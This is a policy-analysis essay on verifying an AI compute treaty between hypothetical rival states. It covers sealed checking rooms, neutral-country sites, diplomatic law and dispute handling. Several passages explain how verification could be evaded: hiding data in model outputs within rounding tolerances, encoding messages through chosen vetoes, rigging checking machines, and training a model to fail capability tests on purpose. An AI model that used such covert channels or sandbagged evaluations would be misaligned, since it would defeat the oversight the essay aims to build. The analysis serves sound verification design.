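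Cankaya and colleagues have simulated the device in Python but have not built it. The simulation ran at about 39 megabits per second, whereas they estimate that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs serving customers would send out about 40 gigabytes per second, some 8,000 times as much. They expect proper hardware to close the gap. Other engineers have scrubbed traffic at more than 100 gigabits per second, and hashing circuits that handle about 410 gigabits per second would take up roughly 13% of a $4,000 chip. These are good reasons to think each part will work. But the earlier scrubbing devices were designed for settings where one party trusted the whole machine, so they provide little evidence about whether the parts will work together between rivals.

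Storage should not be an obstacle. In the worst case that Cankaya and colleagues consider, Belmark would keep 200 petabytes of hashes a year and Arvia 1,260 petabytes of traffic. Arvia's hard drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre. Hashing many packets together would greatly reduce the amount Belmark has to store. It would also protect Arvia's customers, because if a token were hashed on its own, Belmark could identify it by trying all 200,000 or so possibilities.

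The largest remaining leak is through the AI model's answers. If the check on those answers tolerates small rounding differences, Arvia can use the tolerance to hide about 0.1 bits in each token. A cluster of 200,000 GPUs producing 2,000 tokens per second each could then send out 40 megabits of hidden data per second, enough to export a one-terabyte model in under three days. Faked hardware failures would carry only about a thousand bits a day. Requiring recomputed answers to match exactly would remove most of the leak through the answers. A cluster that only trains has little reason to send out so much data, so the states could also set a low limit on its outgoing traffic until the run ends.

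Even a perfect gateway would not reveal secret work on the chips if the useful result were very small, such as the answer to a yes-or-no question. Cankaya and colleagues leave detecting such work to other checks on how busy the chips are, and assume guards have closed every other route out of the building.

### What Amodo and Lucid are building

Two companies are now working on hardware. One of them, the engineering firm Amodo, is building a pilot on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. The pilot combines network taps with DiFR, a method for recomputing a model's outputs while allowing for small numerical differences. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* also lists work on tap design, packet hashing, power analysis and wiping memory, but gives no measurements.

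*Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes how the start-up Lucid plans to fit monitoring equipment to two servers with eight H100s each, inside a government-funded research institute. The equipment is meant to support claims about where the chips are, what work they do and which model they have loaded. The institute will attack the system according to a plan that Lucid does not see in advance, and publish the results even if they are bad. Targets for the 18-month project include estimating the amount of computing from power use to within 10% and detecting when somebody moves a GPU.

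Lucid's first version will be a useful test of monitoring equipment in a working cluster, but it won't test rival machines that check each other. It relies partly on secure enclaves, which Arvia and Belmark have good reason to distrust. Lucid says that it will not be good enough for a treaty, and that nobody has worked out how to scale from two servers to a hundred thousand chips. Lucid also plans to build recomputation prototypes for outsiders to attack.

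According to Lucid, a progress review by Amodo rates physical security, tap installation and the security of recomputation servers as "not on track", and says nobody has started testing recomputation against attacks. The sealed room is therefore one of the least developed parts of the design, even though the whole design depends on it.

There is also a shortage of people to build it. About 40 researchers and company representatives met in Berkeley and mostly agreed on this general approach, which combines off-chip devices that engineers can add to existing data centres with a checking cluster that can send out very little information. But Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, which reports on the meeting, describes the number of people in mainland China working on AI verification for treaties as essentially zero. If China had to rely on a machine that Americans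 had designed, it would lose the main benefit of having its own.

### When the machines disagree

If a finding requires both machines to agree, either state can block it. Arvia could cheat and, when Belmark's machine finds the mismatch, have its own machine report a match. Arvia wouldn't get a clean result either, so cheating would still carry a risk. But Belmark could also deny an honest Arvia a clean result by having its machine report a false mismatch, and outsiders couldn't tell the two cases apart.

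Cankaya recommends at least three machines, one of them from a third party, but still requires them to agree before any output is released. The states could instead accept any result that two of the three machines support, so that neither state could block a result alone. But whenever Arvia's and Belmark's machines disagreed, the third party's machine would decide the outcome, so the states would again need a referee they both accepted.

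Machines can give wrong answers even when no one has tampered with them. Suppose each one independently gives a wrong answer once in 10,000 checks. Two machines will disagree about twice in 10,000 checks, because either can fail. A majority vote among three machines fails only if at least two are wrong in the same check. There are three possible pairs, and each pair fails together with probability (1/10,000)², so the vote fails about three times in 100 million checks.

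| Rule | What one dishonest machine can do | What two dishonest machines can do | How often honest faults prevent a correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two machines, both must agree | Block any result | Release a false result | 2 in 10,000 |
| Three machines, all must agree | Block any result | Block any result | 3 in 10,000 |
| Three machines, two must agree | Nothing, if the other two work | Release a false result | 3 in 100 million |

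Over 300 checks, the chance that accidental faults would block at least one result is about 6% under the first rule and 9% under the second. Under majority voting, it is about one in 100,000. Majority voting therefore handles accidents much better, but it protects Arvia's secrets less well. If Belmark secretly controlled the third party's machine, that machine and Belmark's own could leak secrets by encoding them in false results, and Arvia's machine could not stop them.

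Belmark's machine can also use vetoes to send a coded message, by choosing which checks to spoil. Even if the fault limit Cankaya wants were only three in 300 checks, the machine could place those three faults in about 4.5 million ways, enough to convey 22 bits.

The rate of one failure in 10,000 is also much too low for checks as large as Arvia's. At the silent chip error rate that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues give, a machine repeating an 11,000 GPU-hour segment would average 0.1 to 1.1 errors. Before voting, each state would have to run every segment twice on its own chips and repeat any step where the hashes differed. It would then need 3,000 chips in the room instead of 1,500.

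The machines' failures would not be fully independent. The machines must give identical bits, which tempts their builders to share software, and a shared bug could make all of them wrong. If 1% of failures came from a cause that affected at least two machines, a majority vote would fail about once in a million checks, over 30 times as often as if all failures were independent. Cankaya wants machines with independently sourced parts and as little shared code as possible.

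For arithmetic, the dispute game is a better option than voting. If two machines repeat the same segment and get different results, the game can narrow the difference to a few numbers, which Arvia can publish. The states could agree in advance that a machine that doesn't take part loses. The veto would then protect Arvia's secrets without letting either side suppress a correct calculation for long.

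Comparing answers does not work for screening that depends on judgement. Cankaya suggests that AI models could inspect the work for forbidden uses, but two honest models might well disagree about the same training data. One of his readers pointed out that such inspectors would raise false alarms, and that a cheat could hide among these until the other side learned to ignore them. People would have to decide, using the text of the agreement, whether a particular disagreement points to a breach.

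### Computing on data that neither machine can read

In the sealed room, Belmark's machine reads Arvia's weights, and only walls, guards and glass stop the weights from leaving. Multi-party computation is a cryptographic technique that lets several computers calculate a result together without revealing their inputs to one another.

In a simple version, Arvia splits each secret number *x* into two shares. It gives Belmark a random number *r* and keeps *x* − *r*, using arithmetic that wraps around at a fixed size so that each share on its own looks random. To add two secret numbers, each state adds its own shares. To multiply *x* and *y*, the states need shares of two random numbers *a* and *b* and of their product *c*, prepared in advance so that neither state knows the full values. They reveal *x* − *a* and *y* − *b*, which give nothing away because *a* and *b* are secret, and use the identity

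*xy* = *c* + (*x* − *a*)*b* + (*y* − *b*)*a* + (*x* − *a*)(*y* − *b*).

Each state can now work out its share of *xy* without learning *x* or *y*. Stronger versions attach a secret check value to every share, so a state that sends a false number almost certainly gets caught.

Multi-party computation is slow mainly because the states have to send so many numbers back and forth. An H100 running at full speed takes about a millisecond to multiply 2,048 rows of numbers by a 16,384 × 16,384 matrix. Multi-party computation can treat each matrix as a single object, but each state still has to send about 300 million masked numbers, or 2.4 gigabytes at eight bytes each. Over a link of 100 gigabits per second, that takes about 0.2 seconds, some 175 times as long as the plain calculation.

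That figure is for whole numbers. To imitate a chip's rounding, the states would have to handle each of the 550 billion products separately. Each state would send at least 8.8 terabytes, which would take about 12 minutes, or more than 600,000 times as long as the plain calculation. Preparing the random numbers and protecting against cheating would add to this. The states therefore could not feasibly check 300 segments of Arvia's run this way.

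The technique would also leave the veto in place. Either state can stop sending messages, and no two-party protocol can guarantee in general that both get the answer. The technique would also conflict with Cankaya's rule that confidential data must never leave the building, even in encrypted form, unless Belmark's computer stayed in the sealed room. If Belmark kept its shares elsewhere and later stole Arvia's, it could reconstruct the model.

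Multi-party computation could still be useful for small tasks in which both states have something to hide. Belmark might want to know whether Arvia trained on any of a few thousand documents about weapons, without revealing which documents worry it. Arvia would contribute its data, Belmark would contribute its list, and both would learn only the number of matches. Comparing the two as lists of hashes takes far less communication than repeating even one training step. A zero-knowledge proof is less suitable here because it is meant for a secret that only one side holds.

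## Could the checking computers stand in a neutral country?

Cankaya's sealed room would stand inside the Prover's data centre, where Arvia would control the power, the roads and the only exit. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, would instead put the checking computers in a third country not closely aligned with either rival, at a site they call a neutral mutually verified data centre. The rivals would inspect and guard it together, and neither could read the other's data there. The proposal starts from deliberately pessimistic assumptions, including that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work and that a treaty may have to cover that work.

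### From Arvia's cluster to the neutral site

Suppose that a third invented state, Corland, agrees to be the host. A check would go as follows:

1. Both rivals inspect Arvia's data centre and the one in Corland, and go on monitoring both.
2. While Arvia trains its model, its data centre produces commitments to the data, code and weights, through secure enclaves on the chips or through network taps. Both rivals receive them.
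3. Arvia later encrypts the records behind the commitments and sends them to Corland. Belmark sends its own encrypted tests.
4. The computers in Corland decrypt the records and check them against the commitments.
5. The computers run the tests and send the result to both rivals.
6. The computers delete the records in a way that both rivals can verify.

Belmark may have as much to hide as Arvia. If Belmark tests Arvia's model for a forbidden ability, such as helping to design a pathogen, Arvia could train the model to fail on purpose once it had seen the questions. Harack and colleagues therefore let each side read the code before it runs but keep some of its own data hidden. Each side can also test the other's hidden data for anything malicious. A gateway could use one key from each state to encrypt everything that leaves the building, so that neither state could read a stolen copy alone.

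When a test gives an unclear answer, Harack and colleagues would let human assessors look at parts of the record, if Arvia agreed. The assessors would report a single bit per judgement, perhaps using a flag that both sides can see from outside the building. Because their memories can't be wiped like a computer's, they might have to accept a ban of several years on working for any state or major AI company. At the extreme, they might have to live in isolation for years, which Harack and colleagues consider unworkable in most cases.

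The design has limits that would remain in any country. It can apply only rules that programs or assessors can check against digital records, and it can't by itself cover a model that uses the internet while it works. It also relies on secure enclaves in Corland. Arvia and Belmark would distrust these enclaves as much there as anywhere else, so they might install two rival machines instead.

Moving the records would be fairly easy. A checkpoint with the Adam optimizer's state takes about 12 bytes per weight, or 4.9 terabytes for a model with 405 billion weights. The starting checkpoints for 300 randomly drawn segments would fill about 1.5 petabytes. A link of 100 gigabits per second could transfer them in 32 hours, or a courier could carry them on about 60 large hard drives.

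Keeping Arvia's data secret on the way to the neutral country is harder, because Belmark could record the encrypted traffic and store it for decades in the hope of stealing the key or breaking the cipher. Cankaya's rule that confidential data must never leave the Prover's building, even encrypted, prevents this. Harack and colleagues accept the risk in return for a site that Arvia doesn't control.

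The better design probably depends on the check. Recomputing 300 segments in Corland would require Arvia to send 300 versions of its whole model there, and the site would need the same 1,500 or so chips as the sealed room. If the dispute game narrows a mismatch to a few numbers, Arvia can publish them, so a neutral site adds little for that check either. The case for Corland is strongest when Belmark's tests are secret too, because running them in a sealed room in Arvia would expose them to the state being tested.

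A neutral site also wouldn't keep foreign inspectors out of Arvia, because they would still have to confirm that the commitments came from the declared cluster. Scher and Thiergart advise states not to put AI data centres on military bases, because inspectors there might learn other secrets. That advice would still apply if the checking computers were in Corland.

### Who could seize the site, cut it off or spy on it?

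The rivals could post their own guards at a data centre, as embassies do, but Harack and colleagues point out that a host can always take a site by force. The host can also restrict which people and equipment go in, and listen for signals coming out. Moving the computers to Corland transfers these powers from Arvia to Corland.

| Location | Who could seize it, and what would they gain? | Who could cut it off? | Who is best placed to spy? |
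|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed room in Arvia | Arvia: Belmark's machine and tests | Arvia | Arvia, on Belmark's tests |
| One site in Corland | Corland: whatever both rivals have there at the time | Corland | Corland, on both rivals |
| Several neutral sites, all holding the records | Any of the hosts: both rivals' secrets | No single host | All the hosts |
| Several neutral sites, used one at a time | Any of the hosts, but only the active site holds secrets | No single host for long | The host of the active site |

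Arvia could stop a check at any of these sites by refusing to send its records, but it would have to refuse openly. If the computers were in its own territory, it could stop the check and blame a power cut.

If Corland's soldiers broke in during a check, they would find at least one checkpoint, and therefore the complete model. Deleting the records after each check shortens the time in which they could be stolen but doesn't reduce what a thief would get. Harack and colleagues suggest that each rival might keep the right to wipe or destroy every device with a memory, without asking the other. Arvia could abuse this right by wiping the machines just before a test it was going to fail. The commitments would survive, so Belmark could demand that Arvia submit the same records again. But without a deadline for resubmitting them, Arvia could block the test indefinitely.

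Harack and colleagues think that hosting would give Corland little diplomatic or military power, apart from the danger to the secrets. That seems too optimistic if there is only one site. If every check under the agreement had to pass through Corland, its government could demand favours for keeping the building open. Harack and colleagues propose putting sites in several countries to prevent this, so that no host could gain much by threatening to close one.

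More sites make interruptions less likely but theft more likely. Suppose each of three sites has a 5% chance per year of the host taking control of it, independently of the others. The chance of losing all three in the same year is one in 8,000, but the chance of losing at least one is about 14%. If all three hold Arvia's records, the risk of theft is nearly three times what it would be with one site. The rivals could instead keep two sites empty and ready, and send records there only if the active one closed.

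Harack and colleagues also consider putting much more computing on neutral ground, including the training itself. The records would then never have to leave the building to be checked, and there would be fewer data centres to monitor. Each state would also risk losing chips if it quit the agreement. If Arvia kept 5,000 of its 50,000 chips in Corland, it could lose a tenth of its computing power. The two rivals could gradually increase the share of chips they keep there, in step with each other. But a building full of valuable chips would be more tempting to seize than a small checking site, and it would raise more problems under export controls and the law of neutrality.

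Harack and colleagues say construction could start immediately, but nobody has publicly described a robust way to protect such a site against a capable state. Cutting all its connections would help against hackers, but the cameras and sensors that reassure each rival have to send their readings out somehow. Harack and colleagues rate rules about data-centre computing as unverifiable today but verifiable after five years of serious effort, and they call the neutral data centre a major crux for AI verification.

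### What diplomatic law would protect

The Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations of 1961 forbids the host country's officials to enter an embassy without the consent of the head of mission. It protects the property inside from search and seizure, and protects the embassy's archives wherever they are. The host may not open or detain a diplomatic bag, and countries that official messages pass through must give them, including coded ones, the same protection as the host does.

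Much of this seems well suited to servers, keys and data in transit. A server inside a real embassy is embassy property, and Arvia's diplomats could keep the decryption key in their archives and send it to the site in a diplomatic bag. But the Convention protects an embassy as the office of one state, which represents that state and negotiates for it. In Digital Watch's *Rethinking the digital embassy concept*, Jovan Kurbalija objects that a protected data vault does neither, so it isn't an embassy in the traditional sense. A building shared by two rivals would fit the definition even less well. The protection of messages covers an embassy's official correspondence, and the weights of a company's model would hardly count as that. A law against interception also does little against a wiretap that nobody notices, so Arvia would depend mainly on encryption.

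Enforcement is also uncertain. Microsoft's *Diplomatic immunity for data* quotes Professor Walden, who finds it "somewhat doubtful" that the Convention's rules could be enforced. A host might not treat a rack of servers like a consular post. Even undisputed immunity can fail, as it did in 1979, when militants seized the American embassy in Tehran and the Iranian government endorsed the occupation. The International Court of Justice ruled against Iran the following May, but the hostages did not come home until January 1981. By then, Iranians had begun piecing together the embassy's shredded papers. Similarly, even if a court ordered Corland to return stolen weights, Corland would keep what it had learned from them.

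Headquarters agreements, which are treaties between an international organisation and the country where it has its offices, are a closer fit. Under the 1947 agreement for the UN's headquarters in New York, American officials may enter only with the Secretary-General's consent. Such treaties typically also protect the organisation's property and archives and give its staff immunity for their official acts. If an international organisation owned the servers in Corland, the two rivals wouldn't have to divide ownership, though they would still have to agree on who ran the organisation.

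Protecting a building doesn't guarantee that people can get to it. In 1988 the United States refused a visa to Yasser Arafat, the Palestinian leader, who wanted to address the UN General Assembly in New York, so the Assembly moved its debate to Geneva. Arvia and Belmark couldn't move a data centre as easily if Corland turned away an engineer, so their agreement would have to require Corland to admit anyone on an agreed list.

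### Estonia's servers in Luxembourg

The best worked example is a data embassy, a protected set of servers that one state keeps in another. Estonia wanted a copy of its government data abroad and signed a treaty with Luxembourg on 20 June 2017. According to Microsoft, Estonia's Laura Kask explained that the country did not want to be the first to test in court whether the Vienna Convention covered such a copy. The treaty's full text is in the bill that Luxembourg's government submitted to parliament, the Chambre des Députés' *Projet de loi portant approbation du „Agreement between the Grand Duchy* (2017).

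The treaty's preamble says the Vienna Convention is "not sufficient" for hosting data. The government's memorandum adds that the centre isn't an embassy and isn't covered by the Convention. The treaty therefore recreates the necessary protections. Luxembourg's officials, police and soldiers may not enter without the approval of Estonia's authorised representative. Estonia's equipment and software licences are immune from "every form of legal process". All data on the servers counts as Estonian archives, which nobody in Luxembourg may search or seize. Estonia may encrypt its communications and send storage devices by diplomatic courier, and Luxembourg may not censor or restrict them.

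On paper, this covers servers, stored data and data in transit through Luxembourg. The treaty doesn't mention keys, but a key stored on the servers would be part of the archives. Arvia and Belmark could copy many of these clauses, though several work only because Estonia is the sole tenant and Luxembourg is its ally.

The rule on entry has an exception for fires and other emergencies that require immediate action, when the treaty presumes that Estonia approves. Corland could use a false alarm to get inside, so Arvia and Belmark might prefer automatic fire suppression and a system that wipes the memory before the doors open.

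The treaty gives no immunity to people. Estonia probably needs few staff on site, but the rivals would want their own guards and engineers there around the clock. Without immunity, Corland's police could arrest one of Belmark's engineers and question her about Arvia's model.

Ownership of the building would be another problem. Estonia's servers are in a data centre owned by Luxembourg's government, according to the OECD's public-sector innovation observatory (OPSI). Under the memorandum, Luxembourg guarantees physical security to NATO standards, which both countries already use. Rivals have no such common standard and would fear hidden devices in walls the host had built. They might insist on watching the construction from the start. Harack and colleagues note that searching every part of an existing building could offset some of the savings from not building a new one.

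Disputes between Estonia and Luxembourg go to three arbitrators. Each state has two months to appoint one, and those two choose a third from another country. If the tribunal isn't complete after three months, either state can ask the President of the International Court of Justice to make the remaining appointments. The tribunal's decision is final. Arvia's whole training run takes only 93 days, so it could be over before the arbitrators first met. The procedure suits a disagreement about rent, but the rivals would need a much faster one for questions such as whether a guard may enter, plus a rule for appointing arbitrators when there are three parties.

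### Other laws and possible hosts

Other countries have since taken up the idea. Monaco opened an e-embassy in Luxembourg in July 2021, according to the Government of Luxembourg's *E-embassies in Luxembourg*. Saudi Arabia published a draft Global AI Hub Law for consultation in April 2025. CMS's *Shaping the future of data sovereignty* describes the three kinds of hub in the draft law. A foreign government would run a private hub solely for its own use, under its own law. An approved operator would run an extended hub, and a service provider incorporated in Saudi Arabia would run a virtual hub for its customers.

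Under Saudi Arabia's draft Global AI Hub Law, a private hub comes closest to what the rivals need because it would have sovereign immunities, as Bird & Bird's *KSA* (2025) explains. The foreign government would first have to sign a bilateral agreement with Saudi Arabia, and its terms would determine how the foreign government's law applied, according to Clyde & Co's *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction* (2025). But a private hub is for one government's "sole use", so it would not suit two governments that distrust each other. If Arvia held the hub, Arvian law would govern Belmark's machine. CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia* lists the draft as not yet enacted.

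The World Economic Forum's *AI Infrastructure in the Age of Sovereignty* (2026) proposes a common framework for such sites. Agreements would strictly limit the host's requests for access and require each one to be logged. An independent body, such as a joint commission, would regularly review audits and important changes. The operators would rehearse moving the work elsewhere, because diplomatic tension could interrupt access. The framework also suggests protecting tenants for a fixed period against surges in the host's own demand. These measures would suit Arvia and Belmark, especially the rehearsals, which would show whether a standby site could take over.

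Switzerland and Malaysia have presented themselves as hosts for digital embassies. Digital Watch's *Digital Embassies for Sovereign AI* (2026) reports on a session at Davos in January 2026, where the Swiss state secretary Alexandre Fasel called for a "Vienna Convention for digital embassies" so that states needn't negotiate each agreement from scratch. He cited Switzerland's neutrality and stability. Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, emphasised energy, water and quick approvals. Both were talking about governments that need computing capacity abroad, and neither offered to host checks between rivals.

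Fortune (2026) describes Singapore as a place that has long promised to be trustworthy to all sides. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have opened labs there, and the Chinese company Tencent has expanded its investment, though offices are a much smaller commitment than a site that holds state secrets. A country that depends on AI companies from both sides would have good reason to treat both sides equally, but either side could also put pressure on it.

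Neutral governments can't always vouch for what happens on their territory. In 1970 the American and West German intelligence services secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of encryption machines, and for decades the company sold many governments machines whose messages the two services could read. Switzerland's neutrality was part of the company's appeal. Arvia and Belmark would have to inspect a site in Switzerland as thoroughly as one anywhere else.

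### Export controls and foreign courts

Even if a host country promises not to touch the chips, it can't guarantee that they will arrive, because the country that makes them can require an export licence. That country's rules may still apply after the chips leave. American export controls, for example, can also cover sending a chip from one foreign country to another and sharing controlled technical information with a foreign national.

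Computer Weekly reported in 2025 that political analysts and industry insiders expected the Saudi draft law to help the kingdom obtain restricted American AI chips, because it offered foreign computer systems embassy status. The law was still a draft when the United States scrapped the controls blocking those exports and Nvidia announced a deal to ship 18,000 chips, so the American decision mattered more than embassy status.

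Suppose Arvia makes the best chips and bans their sale to Belmark. Arvia could license 1,500 for use only in neutral Corland, but Belmark's engineers would want to take some apart to check for tampering, which would expose technology that Arvia wants to keep from them. Arvia could also stop the checks by refusing to supply spares. If 5% of the chips failed each year, the site would need 75 replacements annually. The rivals could store 375 spares in Corland from the start, enough for five years, and choose at random which ones to inspect. If a third country made the chips, it would have to sign up to the arrangement too. Using older chips that Arvia doesn't restrict would avoid much of this trouble, but the checks would take longer.

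Courts outside Corland might still give orders to the company running the site. The immunity that Luxembourg granted Estonia binds Luxembourg, but not courts elsewhere. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can require a provider under American jurisdiction to hand over data it controls, wherever the data is stored. If an Arvian cloud company ran the site, an Arvian court could probably order it to copy Belmark's tests. The rivals should therefore choose an operator with no parent company or important business in either state, and give it no decryption keys. The operator could then hand over only encrypted data, though its staff might still be able to tamper with machines that are processing decrypted records.

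Even a clear immunity may take time to enforce. In October 2012 a court in Ghana detained the *Libertad*, an Argentine navy training ship, at the request of an investment fund that held unpaid Argentine bonds. Warships are immune from seizure, but the *Libertad* stayed in port until an international tribunal ordered its release in December. If a creditor of Belmark got a court in Corland to freeze the equipment for that long, most of a training run could go unchecked. Corland could reduce the risk by passing a law in advance that requires its courts to reject such claims.

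### War and the end of the agreement

The Estonian treaty doesn't mention armed conflict, but it gives the servers the same priority as diplomatic missions if an event beyond the parties' control interrupts communications. The Vienna Convention goes further by obliging a host to respect and protect an embassy's premises, property and archives even in war. A treaty for the neutral site would have to state a similar duty explicitly.

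If Arvia and Belmark went to war, Corland would also have duties as a neutral. The Hague Convention of 1907 on neutral powers in land war forbids the warring states to set up equipment on neutral soil for communicating with their forces, and the neutral state must not allow it. If the neutral state restricts the use of communications equipment, it must restrict both sides equally. A site that only checked past training runs would probably cause no difficulty, but if Arvia ran AI models there to plan its operations, Belmark could accuse Corland of helping its enemy. The treaty could prevent this dispute by requiring Corland to lock the building and both rivals to wipe their machines as soon as fighting began.

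Another country could also attack Corland. The European powers made Luxembourg neutral by treaty in 1867, and Germany invaded it in 1914 and again in 1940. An occupying army wouldn't feel bound by a lease, so the rivals would need a way to wipe the machines without the host's help.

Either Estonia or Luxembourg can end their treaty with 24 months' notice. Luxembourg must then hand the equipment and data only to Estonia's authorised representative. If nobody can identify that representative, Luxembourg must protect everything as it protects its own archives until a legal representative of Estonia comes forward. This clause would matter if an invader had driven out the Estonian government.

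Returning the equipment is harder with two tenants. Belmark paid for its machine, but the machine has processed Arvia's weights, and Arvia can't be sure that no trace remains. If the chips came from Arvia, its export controls might also forbid sending them to Belmark. Destroying the equipment in front of both sides would solve both problems. Destroying 1,500 chips at $30,000 each would cost $45 million, which is a small sum for two states that are training frontier models. The notice period for ending the lease would have to be long enough to open another site, or the rivals would have no agreed place to check their commitments.

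### A Scottish court on Dutch soil

States have used neutral ground before to resolve a disagreement over who would judge an accusation. In December 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over the Scottish town of Lockerbie and killed 270 people. Britain and the United States accused two Libyans, but Libya refused to send them to either country for trial. In 1998 the governments settled on a Scottish court sitting in the Netherlands.

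A treaty between Britain and the Netherlands set aside Camp Zeist, a former air base near Utrecht, for the Lockerbie trial. Three Scottish judges heard the case under Scottish law and procedure, without the usual jury. Dutch officials needed the court's consent to enter its premises. The Netherlands agreed to host only this case and any appeal. Libya handed over the two suspects in April 1999, and the UN suspended its sanctions. In January 2001 the judges convicted Abdelbaset al-Megrahi and acquitted Lamin Khalifah Fhimah. After Megrahi lost his appeal in 2002, he went to prison in Scotland and the court left Camp Zeist.

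The arrangement shows that a host can let another state apply its own procedure on the host's soil for a single purpose and a limited time. Corland could do the same for Belmark's tests. But Camp Zeist had to hold two defendants and some evidence, most of which would become public at the trial. The site in Corland would have to operate for years and hold information that both sides want to keep secret.

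Moving the trial to a neutral location did not change which country the judges came from. Libya accepted this arrangement, but it did not prevent disputes over the verdict. Hans Köchler, an international observer nominated by the UN Secretary-General, criticised the trial as unfair and suspected political influence.

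## When does a failed check count as a breach?

Moving the computers to Corland would change who controls the building but wouldn't make a failed check easier to interpret. A mismatch may come from cheating, a chip error in either computation, a software difference or a machine that Belmark has rigged. Cankaya calls the difficulty of telling these apart the attribution problem. A cheat has less reason to fear the checks if it can pass off any anomaly as a malfunction, but if the Verifier treats every bug as deliberate, false accusations will soon destroy the agreement. Cankaya compares this danger to the overconfident claims that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction.

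### How many alarms would be real?

Suppose the two states run a million checks a year, and one honest computation in 100,000 fails its check. They will see about ten false alarms a year. If there is also one real violation and a check catches it, only one alarm in 11, or about 9%, indicates a breach.

If *N* checks have a false-alarm rate *f* and catch *V* real violations, the share of alarms that are real is about *V*/(*V* + *Nf*). The states can measure *f* by testing the system, but *V* depends on how often Arvia cheats, which Belmark doesn't know. If the checks produce ten false alarms a year and Belmark expects them to catch one violation a year, it would put the chance that an alarm is real at 1/11, or about 9%. A neutral observer who expects them to catch one every ten years would put it at 0.1/10.1, or about 1%. The two could therefore agree on every measurement and still draw very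 different conclusions from the same alarm.

The number of checks may be far higher than a million a year. Cankaya expects a working system to screen millions of workloads a day, and at the same error rate, even a million a day would produce ten false alarms daily.

Estimates of *f* also vary enormously. Arvia's run takes about 112 million GPU-hours. Baker and colleagues call hardware errors very rare and cite studies that found between one and thirty memory errors per billion device-hours, or at most three in the whole run. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) cites six interruptions that Meta attributed to silent data corruption, in which hardware gives a wrong result without warning, during 54 days of training on about 16,000 chips. At that rate, Arvia's run would have about 30 interruptions. The error rate that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues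 use would give between 1,100 and 11,000 errors. These figures measure different things, since a run can contain many errors that never interrupt it. Arvia and Belmark would have to measure the rate on their own equipment before they could agree on how many failures were normal.

### What a repeat can rule out

The obvious response to a mismatch is to run the computation again on another machine. If random faults are independent, the chance that both machines fail on the same check is one in ten billion. With a million checks a year, that would happen about once in 10,000 years.

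A second run has to use a different machine, because faulty chips don't fail consistently. Ma and colleagues trained models on 15 servers that had failed a cloud company's tests and compared the results with those from healthy servers, which always agreed with each other. Three of the 15 faulty servers made no errors in one experiment, but all three made some in another. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) describes intermittent faults that return only at certain temperatures, workloads or power levels.

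| Cause of the mismatch | Repeat on other hardware, same software | Repeat with exactly the software Arvia used |
|---|---|---|
| Random fault in the checking machine | Mismatch disappears | Mismatch disappears |
| Belmark rigged its machine | Disappears if Belmark doesn't control the new machine | Disappears if Belmark doesn't control the new machine |
| The two sides used different software | Mismatch remains | Mismatch disappears |
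| Random fault in Arvia's original run | Mismatch remains | Mismatch remains |
| Arvia cheated | Mismatch remains | Mismatch remains |

Repeating a check won't remove a software difference, because the difference isn't random. If Belmark's library adds numbers in a different order from Arvia's, a thousand healthy chips running that library will all produce results that differ from Arvia's record in the same way. Ma and colleagues used the same compiler on both sides so that any difference had to come from the hardware. To find a software difference, the states have to keep the chips the same and change the software. Many segments failing at once is also a useful clue, since a faulty library would probably cause that.

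A fault in Arvia's original run is harder to tell from cheating, because every healthy machine will produce a result that differs from the committed one. But once a dispute game has found the first wrong operation, the share of numbers that are wrong there helps distinguish the two. On most of the servers that Ma and colleagues tested, fewer than one number in 10,000 was wrong, and on the worst, about 3% were wrong in one type of operation. Weights copied in from a secret run would differ almost everywhere, though a small deliberate change could still pass for a fault.

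Arvia could avoid some of these cases by catching errors before it commits to them. *TrainSDC* (2026) tests a detector that makes the computer repeat a suspicious step before updating the weights. The detector caught 71% of the faults injected into one small model and 63% in another. It raised one false alarm in 1,628 fault-free steps. One alarm is too few to estimate a rate reliably, but at that rate a million checks would produce about 600 false alarms. That would hardly matter if each alarm only made Arvia repeat a step, but it would be intolerable if each one started an investigation.

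### When a state stops answering

An investigation needs deadlines, or a cheater could stall forever. Some blockchains use dispute games to settle claims about computations done elsewhere. *Hollow Victory* (2025) presents a model in which both sides put up a deposit, and a dispute ends when either the referee runs the disputed step or one side runs out of time.

The side that runs out of time loses, even if it was honest. *Dave* (Nehab, Coutinho de Paula and Teixeira, 2024) explains that the referee can't tell whether a silent party is refusing to answer or an attacker is blocking its messages. Designers therefore assume a limit on how long an attacker could block messages. According to *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* (2025), the major systems allow about seven days for a challenge.

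Allowing a week for every move could stretch one dispute to several dozen weeks. A chess clock, which gives each side a total time for all its moves, cuts this to a week or two. Nehab and colleagues go further by giving each side a short grace period in each round and eliminating a claim only after repeated failures. If the grace period is 24 hours, the limit is seven failures, because an attacker would have to block moves for a full week to cause that many.

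States can't rely on any such limit. Suppose Arvia misses a deadline and blames a power failure. A blackout can last for weeks, but Belmark can check whether the monitored cluster also lost power. The states could agree to pause the deadline only while the cluster is off. Arvia would then gain no training time from a false excuse. If hashes kept arriving from the cluster while the archive was supposedly without power, Belmark would have good reason to be suspicious.

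If Arvia blames a cyberattack for a failed check, the attacker might be Belmark. Under a strict deadline, Belmark could win disputes by sabotage. But if extensions were automatic, Arvia could claim an attack whenever it needed time. A fixed allowance of, say, 30 days of extensions a year would limit both abuses, though a long war would use it up.

If Arvia cites national security, more time won't help, because it can answer but refuses to. The states should agree beforehand on less revealing ways to answer, such as a zero-knowledge proof of the disputed operation. If Arvia refuses those too, the deadline should still apply.

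### Whom each default favours

| If Arvia doesn't answer in time | Whom the rule favours | How a state could abuse it |
|---|---|---|
| Arvia has broken the cap | Belmark | Belmark could cause the delay |
| Arvia keeps its clean record | Arvia | Arvia could cheat and never answer |
| Arvia has broken a duty to cooperate, but not the cap | Neither strongly | Arvia could accept the lesser charge to hide a worse one |
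| The disputed run stops until Arvia answers | Belmark, especially if Arvia is ahead | Belmark could start disputes to slow Arvia down |
| Belmark may stop complying too | The state that would lose less if the agreement collapsed | Belmark could use a missed deadline as an excuse to leave |

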